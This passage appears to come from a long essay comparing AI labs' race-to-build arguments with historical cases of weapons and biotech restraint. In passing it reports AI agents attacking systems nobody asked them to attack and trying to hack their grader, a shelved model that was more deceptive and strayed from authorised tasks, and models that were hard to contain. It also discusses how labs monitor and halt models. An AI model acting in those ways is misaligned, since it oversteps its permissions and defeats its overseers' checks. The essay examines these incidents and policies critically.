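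There was also little money to be made yet. Once there was, the rules became harder to follow. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used a carrier that the authorities had not yet certified. The team then destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, a precedent often cited by people who want to slow AI, had uncertain benefits. The feared accidents did not happen, perhaps because the precautions helped or perhaps because the experiments were never very dangerous. The authorities relaxed the rules within a few years, and James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, came to regret it. The pause also didn't stop the Soviet Union, whose biologists attended Asilomar while its bioweapons programme, Biopreparat, was setting out to create germs that antibiotics could not kill.

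### Why some held and others failed

| Case | Who had to hold back | Could others check? | Military value | Agreed end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Laboratories in several countries | Yes, by reading journals | Suspected by a few | Vague | Failed when one group published |
| Fission papers, from June 1940 | American physicists and journals | Yes, by reading journals | Widely feared | Publication later | Mostly held during the war |
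| Hydrogen bomb | Two governments | Tests, yes | High | None | Neither held back |
| Biological weapons | All governments | Hardly | Low for the United States | None | America stopped, the Soviets expanded |
| Recombinant DNA | Perhaps a few dozen laboratories | Partly | Not obvious at first | Yes, a meeting | Held for seven months |

The DNA pause had nearly every advantage, so it cannot show which one mattered most. Comparing similar cases helps a little. Many of the same physicists took part in both attempts to keep fission secret, but the second needed agreement in only one country and came as Germany was defeating France.

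The number of people who have to agree matters most when a single defector can ruin the plan. If each laboratory independently has a 90% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 59% with five laboratories and only 12% with twenty. A single defector would have done less damage to the pause on recombinant DNA research. A laboratory that broke the pause would have added its own risk of an accident, but the others' caution would still have reduced the overall risk.

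The 1963 test ban and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention offer the best comparison for judging the effect of verification, because the Soviet Union signed both. It broke the convention but kept the test ban, which other countries could easily check. The test ban was also less demanding, since it allowed underground testing. And detection reveals a breach only after it has happened, as the Americans learned in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing.

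Willingness to stop depended partly on a weapon's military value. Nixon gave up biological weapons, which he thought he could do without, and Oppenheimer's committee made much the same argument about the hydrogen bomb. The committee failed to persuade Truman, who could not be sure that atomic bombs would always be enough. Governments seem to find restraint easiest when they already have another way to deter an attack, so their past restraint is a poor guide to how they would treat a technology with no substitute.

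The biologists found it easier to hold back because they had agreed when the pause would end. A scientist who waited seven months could catch up afterwards, and rivals were waiting too. Breit's promise to print papers later with their original dates similarly made it easier for physicists to delay publication. But a deadline is useful only if people can settle the problem by then. The biologists had a fairly narrow question about laboratory safety, and in four days they answered it well enough to go back to work.

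## What AI companies say about building first, and what they have done

People who feared that AI might be catastrophic founded several of today's *frontier labs*, the companies developing the most capable AI models. They defend their work with the build-it-first argument, which they have used to make three different claims.

The boldest argument AI companies make for building first is that a careful developer should reach powerful AI before anyone else, because whoever gets there first will largely decide how safe it is. A more modest argument is that a careful developer should stay at or near the frontier, where it can study the most capable models and influence rivals and governments. Companies also argue that democracies should have powerful AI before authoritarian states do.

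A company that wants to be first needs a lead long enough to leave time for safety work, while a company that wants influence may be able to get it from second place. Fear of China doesn't give one American company a reason to beat another. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would still be competing with Chinese developers. Anthropic therefore needs a further argument to justify its own place in the race, such as that it is more trustworthy than OpenAI and Google.

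### OpenAI and the fear of Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose results would belong to the world through a nonprofit. OpenAI launched that December. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

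The founders soon applied this reasoning to each other. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, reminded Musk that he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might use AI to create a dictatorship. They objected that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI would let him do the same. Musk left in 2018. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety, and Musk started a rival of his own, xAI, in 2023. Distrust of Google had led, directly or indirectly, to three more companies competing with it.

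In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it expected to need to be at the cutting edge of AI to have influence, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also worried that competition late in AI's development could leave no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

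This promise is unusual because it accepts that another developer might be the right one to finish first. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and it has never announced that one does. By September 2026, the political scientist Dave Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the AI race (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026), and OpenAI was still competing.

### Anthropic and the race to the top

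In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic justified working near the frontier by arguing that some safety problems might appear only in large models, so researchers needed such models to study them. It also said it had held back the first version of its model Claude, trained in the spring of 2022, using it for safety research and releasing it only once the gap with other public models had narrowed. Anthropic promised that if it turned out that nobody could make advanced AI safe, it would "sound the alarm" and help the world prevent its development.

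A month later TechCrunch reported on a pitch to investors in which Anthropic made a commercial argument for being first. It predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it said did better than its rivals' models on most common tests.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the current version of the argument in two essays in the autumn of 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. His middle way was what Anthropic calls a *race to the top*, in which one company's safety practices push its competitors to match them. He now also wanted *pacing*, meaning that companies would slow the growth of AI capabilities,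 without stopping development, so that safety work could keep up.

Two things had changed his mind. First, AI was starting to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

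In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by the race to the top he meant showing that responsible practices are possible, then using competition for staff and customers to spread them, not "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He granted that this works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

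Amodei therefore claims influence and wants democracies to be first, but denies that Anthropic has to win. Some people who know the company describe it differently. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote that its staff were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly (Fortune, 2026). In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode published a list of complaints that included Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded in reply that the company could have handled this better, according to a summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In a footnote to the November essay, Amodei wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading.

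Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is trying to build the first powerful AI or only to gain influence. If influence grows with a company's lead, both aims give it nearly the same reason to get ahead. The difference should show when staying ahead becomes dangerous, because a company that wants only influence could let a rival pass it.

### Four premises

Whether a developer wants to be first or to have influence, its case needs four things to be true:

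- Powerful AI is coming whatever this developer does.
- This developer is more careful than whoever would otherwise be in its place.
- Its position changes what other developers do, and improves their behaviour by more than it hurries them.
- It will hold back when needed.

These premises are hard to satisfy together. AI seems to be coming anyway because several companies are close behind one another, but that also means none of them has much of a lead to give up. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a long critique on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer CA23 infers that Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

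### Whether AI is coming anyway

In the January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". The claim of inevitability looks roughly right for any single company. By Amodei's own account, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one quit, the others would soon reach the same point.

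The argument is less convincing for the companies together. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call for pacing. If the heads of the leading companies all want to go more slowly, the present speed is partly their own choice, though competition law may prevent some agreements between them without government help. OpenAI has since published figures on how well its models predict text, a rough measure of progress that companies usually keep secret. Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic about three months before writing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), calls this "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that its rivals would do the same. Zarkesh adds that OpenAI may also expect to benefit from a pacing rule based on this measure.

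Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who posts online as So8res, is unsure whether it can be right to build something that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that anyone who takes on this responsibility also takes on a greater one, to do everything possible to "change the circumstances" that seem to require it. This is a fair demand, and Amodei's essays partly meet it, since he asks governments to regulate his own company and to seek coordination with China. Soares thinks Amodei should also be much plainer in public about the danger, and complains that he changed the subject when an interviewer asked whether AI could kill everyone.

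### Whether one developer is more careful

Any company can call itself careful, so in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, and two colleagues proposed looking for costly signals. These are promises or actions that would hurt a company if it did not mean them. Toner and her colleagues counted Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as one, and contrasted it with OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT, which had set off a rush among competitors.

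Amodei defended Anthropic in much the same way when he answered Calvin. He listed choices that had lost the company money or political favour, including supporting California's law on frontier AI, strictly filtering its models to stop them helping with biological weapons, delaying its Mythos model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. Perhaps they were, but a frontier lab's ordinary business still speeds up the technology. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, concludes that Anthropic sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

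OpenAI has also given evidence of its sincerity by making sacrifices, including pauses in its research and a cancelled release in 2026. Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well and raced anyway. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

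Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that Anthropic has always focused on possible future catastrophes and neglected the harm its chatbots can do now, such as helping with fraud.

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's founders were sincere, but that their argument gives the company a reason to think badly of its competitors. If its staff judged OpenAI more charitably, they would find it harder to justify their own speed. He found that people who had built their identity on altruism were very uncomfortable with the idea that their work might be harmful. He did not fully see his own motivated reasoning until he left. Outsiders should therefore give the staff's low opinion of rivals less weight, though it may still be right.

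### What rivals copied

There is good evidence that safety practices spread. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks too. Anthropic probably helped by offering a working example early, but it cannot take all the credit. The nonprofit now called METR, which tests frontier models, had helped develop the idea, and the British government had asked companies for such policies before its own summit in November 2023.

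Amodei also describes how responsible practices spread through recruitment. When candidates join because of one, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in it. Nobody has checked this independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them.

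Frontier labs publish safety research that their rivals can use. In 2022 Anthropic described a method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published what they found. But safety research can also speed up the race. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, trained AI systems by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred, partly to make AI do what people want. The same technique later made ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions of people to use, which contributed to the rush that followed.

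Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has made the race considerably faster by pushing the frontier forward itself, by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves AI, and by helping Chinese developers, who can train their models on the answers of better ones (distillation). Mowshowitz describes the company as running a race to superintelligence and a race to the top at once, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate, and because, as Amodei admits, a company can lead on safety without leading on capability.

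Defenders can reply that most of Anthropic's researchers would otherwise have worked for OpenAI or Google and might have sped up the field just as much from there. Even CA23, who thinks the strategy deeply flawed, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic improved those practices or how much it sped up its competitors, so any judgment about which effect matters more is a guess.

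### Promises to hold back

The history of the Responsible Scaling Policy is the best evidence on whether Anthropic will bind itself to hold back. In its first version the company promised to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. It then loosened the policy several times:

| Date | What the policy contained or changed |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | A promise to pause, which Anthropic might relax in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state |
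| October 2024 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without them |
| May 2025 | A narrower security requirement, about a week before Anthropic released the first model that had to meet it |
| February 2026 | No promise to pause alone, but regular risk reports and some outside review |
| By August 2026 | Revised thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for help with biological and chemical weapons |

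Anthropic explained its February 2026 policy change with a version of the build-it-first argument. In a passage that Futurism quotes, it argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to TIME, the new policy still provided for delay if Anthropic's leaders thought both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

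The reasoning has some merit, because a company that paused alone might achieve little and lose its influence. But the company knew it had competitors when it wrote the original policy, and it made the promise anyway. Any developer can also use the argument at any time. A newsletter article, *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, describes the resulting cycle, in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

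OpenAI and Google have also made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its own safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind presents some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it may not adopt unless others do. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The team reportedly never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024.

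### The pauses of 2026

Having weakened their promises, both companies nevertheless held some things back in 2026:

| Company | What it held back | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October | Shelved | It fell short of company standards in alignment tests |
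| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Time to secure its model weights and improve alignment |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | A first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement |

OpenAI described its pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now runs frontier training without live internet access, can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and requires a written, evidence-based argument that a model is safe. It had already paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The Journal had learned that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

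Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

OpenAI stopped training after something had gone wrong, while Anthropic deserves credit for delaying it as a precaution. But OpenAI also cancelled the release of a finished model because of its test results, which is more direct evidence of whether a company will hold back when it finds a problem. Both companies expected to keep competing.

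The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modeled the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the model the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 5% to 7% of its length. Anthropic kept doing research in the meantime, so it could begin the postponed training with better methods. Lifland suspects the estimate is slightly too low.

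The waiting period causes a longer delay in the model, because it slows the loop in which each AI helps to build the next. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but the waiting period probably does have the larger effect. The six weeks may still have been worthwhile, since their main purpose was to protect the AI from theft and train it better.

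### Who checks

Amodei's proposals rely on *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, who check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised in September to admit them and has since begun to do so. Amodei wants the law to require the same of every frontier lab.

Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he writes but thinks his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch. Karpf expects embedded evaluators to fail without government force behind them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that banks admit those supervisors because the law requires it. He predicts that an evaluator who works among Anthropic's staff for a fraction of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to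 Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) give some evidence on both sides. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

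This criticism hurts the case for Anthropic more than the agreement about low risk helps it, because limited capability makes models safer and every developer is working to make them more capable. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it. But it made no cuts, and the reviewers were able to publish the criticism.

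The next review had better terms. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data. Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed. The evaluators again judged the risk of catastrophe low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic sets that threshold itself and had revised it since its previous risk report.

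Employees could be another check on the companies. On 24 November Axios reported that many people at both Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

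OpenAI's history suggests that employees do not always favour caution. In November 2023 its nonprofit board, which had the legal power to put safety before profit, dismissed Altman because it did not think he had been candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Toner had voted to remove him. She and another former director, Tasha McCauley, later wrote in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Karpf agrees, and Amodei does to some extent. In his November essay he asks for a law that would let the government block a model's release and its use inside the company.

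### The charge of bad faith

On 18 November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to go public, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". About 430 people had signed by the next evening (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*).

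The signatories agree on little else. Soares wants to stop the race to superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon is best known for wanting AI to develop faster. A few have run competing AI businesses. Still, the record supports several of their charges. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" is unfair because it published the new policy and its reasons. It also lobbied, giving congressional offices a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. Six weeks later, in the November essay, Amodei argued that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

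The statement singles out Anthropic because it alone markets itself as an AI safety company. This is a reasonable ground for accusing it of hypocrisy, but a poor one for judging it more dangerous than its rivals. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson makes a related criticism that does not assume bad faith. He thinks the company feels free to pursue its business aggressively because it believes in its own commitment to safety. Zarkesh saw something similar inside the company. His colleagues thought Anthropic would do more good than its competitors, so they set a very high bar for any decision that might let it fall behind.

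Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, makes a more modest case for working at such a company. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) explains why he took a job helping to design Claude's character. He does not think that Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, but he thinks careful people inside the companies can still do useful work. This could be true even if founding Anthropic was a mistake, because his refusal to join would not undo it. But his argument does little to show that the company should be racing.

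### Democracies first

The argument that democracies should build AI before authoritarian states do came late. Altman's 2015 email was about Google, and neither OpenAI's Charter nor Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* relied on keeping AI from authoritarian states. By 2024 the leaders of both companies were making this argument. Altman wrote in the Washington Post that a democratic vision for AI had to prevail over an authoritarian one, and Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a lead and use it to win over other countries. In November 2026 Amodei gave the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as one reason nobody should stop or pause development.

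There are good reasons to fear a government that combines powerful AI with secret police and no elections. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) also accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds Amodei's case "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model turns into military domination. He also asks how China would respond to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide one.

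Amodei thinks the rivalry leaves room for caution. He wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which would lengthen the American lead, and to use some of that lead for safety. He also wants the two governments to coordinate, as far as each can verify what the other is doing. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The group expects that making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. It therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to try very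 hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the group would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

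## How far the weapons cases apply to AI companies

Many earlier makers' promises failed. Those failures are a reason to expect the same of AI companies' promises only if the cases people remember are a fair sample of dangerous technologies and AI resembles those technologies in the ways that mattered. Both conditions are doubtful. AI companies also claim that a careful competitor can improve a race by joining it, and models of races are more useful for judging that claim than a list of precedents.

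### Who draws the comparison

Writers who compare AI developers with weapon makers usually choose the atomic bomb. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for the reasons people built something they knew could wipe out humanity. Some believed that nobody can stop a scientific discovery, or that the enemy would build the bomb anyway, and these reasons sound like those of AI developers today. James Chadwick, who later headed the British mission to the Manhattan Project, realised in the spring of 1941 that the bomb was inevitable. He said in 1969 that he had taken sleeping pills every night since that spring. Others could not quite believe in the danger. The chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience in 1904 that whoever controlled atomic energy could destroy the earth, but he did not think it likely.

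Tallarita accepts that the bomb has plausibly made another world war less likely, and concludes that if superintelligent AI is feasible, somebody is extremely likely to build it. As a prediction of how people behave, that conclusion is hard to fault, though it relies on a single case and is less helpful about timing. Chadwick was probably right that some country would build a bomb eventually, but the United States had one by 1945 because it spent $2 billion on it during a war. Makers who call a technology inevitable may still affect whether it arrives in five years or fifteen.

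Two other writers draw nearly opposite lessons from the Manhattan Project. Posner, in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (August 2026), writes that its scientists understood the risks better than anyone but felt powerless to impose limits, and that AI engineers are now raising similar alarms. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes that scientists have considerable influence, and with it a profound responsibility. The Common Dreams article is right about 1940, when a short memorandum by two refugee physicists prompted a government to act, and Posner is right about 1945, when a petition from 70 scientists did not reach the president before Hiroshima. If AI is similar, its developers had most influence before governments and investors committed themselves. But rival employers are eager to hire them, an advantage the scientists at Los Alamos lacked.

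People tend to simplify the bomb's history when they use it to make a point about AI. Posner, for example, describes the thinking behind Einstein's 1939 letter as a plan to win the Second World War, end it sooner and save lives, although Einstein signed it before the war began.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. She finds that many of them do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others draw warnings from failures, for instance that rivals will reject any plan that, like Baruch's, seems to lock in one country's lead. The radical proposals of the 1940s also show that governments can seriously discuss international control. This is a good defence of borrowing ideas, but not of making forecasts. Arguing that AI companies will lose control of their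 technology because the bomb's makers lost control of theirs requires a close similarity between the two cases.

Officials have treated the Manhattan Project as a model for AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites a commission that advised Congress in 2024 to fund a similar programme for advanced AI, and an energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Martin and Halina had objected to the comparison in 2019, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. In their view, the project succeeded because physicists already understood the principles, the goal was clear, the best experts had gathered in one country, money was almost unlimited, and everyone was frightened of Hitler. They thought none of this was true of AI.

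Part of their argument is out of date. They doubted that any single AI project would attract as much money as the bomb, which cost about $30 billion in 2019 prices, and Anthropic alone has since made deals for $500 billion of computing power. But they are still right that people disagree about what would count as success in AI, whereas everyone at the Manhattan Project knew after the Trinity test that it had succeeded. They prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal and governments later had to regulate. The grid is probably a better guide than the Manhattan Project to how AI will spread through the economy, but it doesn't help us judge whether AI could escape human control.

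Other critics worry about the policies that the comparison encourages. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a general-purpose technology differs too much from nuclear technology for nuclear policy to be a guide. A Stanford commentary, CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, think governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. These are sensible objections to treating AI as a kind of bomb, but they matter less to the question of how far to trust makers' promises, because guns, gas and dynamite are as relevant to that question as nuclear weapons.

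### The cases people remember

Gatling and Nobel are famous partly because their stories are ironic. A man who responds to seeing dead soldiers by inventing a machine gun makes a better anecdote than an inventor who correctly said that something dangerous would do more good than harm. The recombinant DNA technique that alarmed biologists in 1974 now supplies most of the world's insulin, but few people cite it in arguments about inventors' promises. People also embellish stories to make them more ironic, since the best-known story about Nobel depends on an obituary that nobody has found.

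Selective memory can badly distort the record. Suppose 100 makers each promised that a dangerous technology would reduce harm, and 30 were wrong. If writers remember 80% of the failures but only 10% of the successes, they will recall 24 failures and 7 successes, and the failure rate will look like 77% instead of 30%.

The record is also biased in the other direction. It cannot include the worst possible failures, because nobody would be left to write the history of a technology that had ended civilisation.

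Even an unbiased record would be too small to give a failure rate. Four of the cases in this history depended on whether a rival was really building the weapon: the German atomic bomb, the missile gap, the hydrogen bomb and biological weapons. The fear was badly exaggerated in the first two and justified in the other two. If these were four independent draws from a large pool of such fears, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share that were justified would run from about 7% to 93%. But they are not independent, since three involve the same two governments. The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. The Soviet Union was working on a hydrogen bomb, but York argued that the United States could have waited for the Soviets to test one first. Hatz reports similar cautions from other researchers, who point out that the atomic bomb is a single case and that we can't directly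 observe what would have happened otherwise.

The cases are more useful for learning how promises fail. Gatling's customers decided how many soldiers to keep, Haber's enemies copied his gas within months, and the Soviet Union got a bomb design from the Manhattan Project. AI companies may or may not face each of these problems.

### What is different about AI

The Gatling gun had one use, while AI can help doctors, programmers and teachers. This is a strong reason to want AI to exist, but a weaker reason for any one company to build it. If AI is coming anyway, most of its benefits will come too, and a company can take credit only for bringing them sooner or making them safer. If AI would prevent a million deaths a year, a month's delay would lead to about 83,000 more deaths. But with eight billion people alive, a month of safety work would save about as many lives on average if it cut the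 chance of everyone dying by one in 100,000. Large benefits therefore favour speed only if the risk of catastrophe is tiny or the extra time would do almost nothing to reduce it.

Civilian uses also make restraint harder. Nixon could give up germ weapons because he had nuclear ones, but no country has a substitute for a technology used throughout its economy. Dynamite is the closest precedent, and governments regulated it.

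Gatling lost control of a gun when he sold it. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers and sells access can refuse a customer, watch for misuse, change the model or withdraw it. No weapon maker in this history had that much control, and it makes a promise about how people will use the product much more believable. The company loses this control if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or if it publishes them, as several developers do. Hatz notes that publishing weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A government might also overrule the company, much as the American government rejected the Franck Report's advice. Even if none of this happens, the companies have largely solved Gatling's problem by keeping power for themselves. Gibbons points out that a few chief executives are making decisions that could eventually harm millions of people,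 and she compares this with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons.

AI might also cause harm that nobody intended. A gun is no less deadly because its inventor meant well, but an AI built by a careful developer might be safer, which supports the companies' argument. The risk of accidents also makes winning the race to build AI less valuable. A country with the bomb could hope to deter others from using theirs, but an AI that nobody can control protects no one, and the threat of retaliation cannot deter an accident. The bomb's makers faced a similar risk in 1942, when Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it almost certainly would not, but AI researchers have no comparable calculation to do.

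AI developers are private firms with investors, so they would lose money and perhaps customers if they paused. Like Nobel and Gatling, but unlike the Manhattan Project, they sell for profit. Martin and Halina observe that a profit-driven industry scatters its experts among competitors instead of directing them all towards one goal. American law could bind every American AI company at once, whereas no authority could order both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop. This weakens any company's claim that it has no choice but to race, at least if it is not also lobbying for such a law. Companies bound by the law would still face foreign competitors.

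Finally, AI companies can see that their rivals are close. Groves had to guess what the Germans were doing, and he guessed wrong, but anyone can try a competitor's AI model. There is therefore much better evidence that somebody else is building powerful AI than there was for a German bomb in 1944. Better secrecy may not lengthen a company's lead. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. Ord expects that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, rival AI teams would stay close behind and leave the leader little time for safety research.

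AI companies may keep their strongest models internal for months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to increase secrecy and make public debate about the risks harder. It adds that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up for speed. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. When *µ* is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than reductions in safety do.

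A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe AI would be as bad as a disaster.

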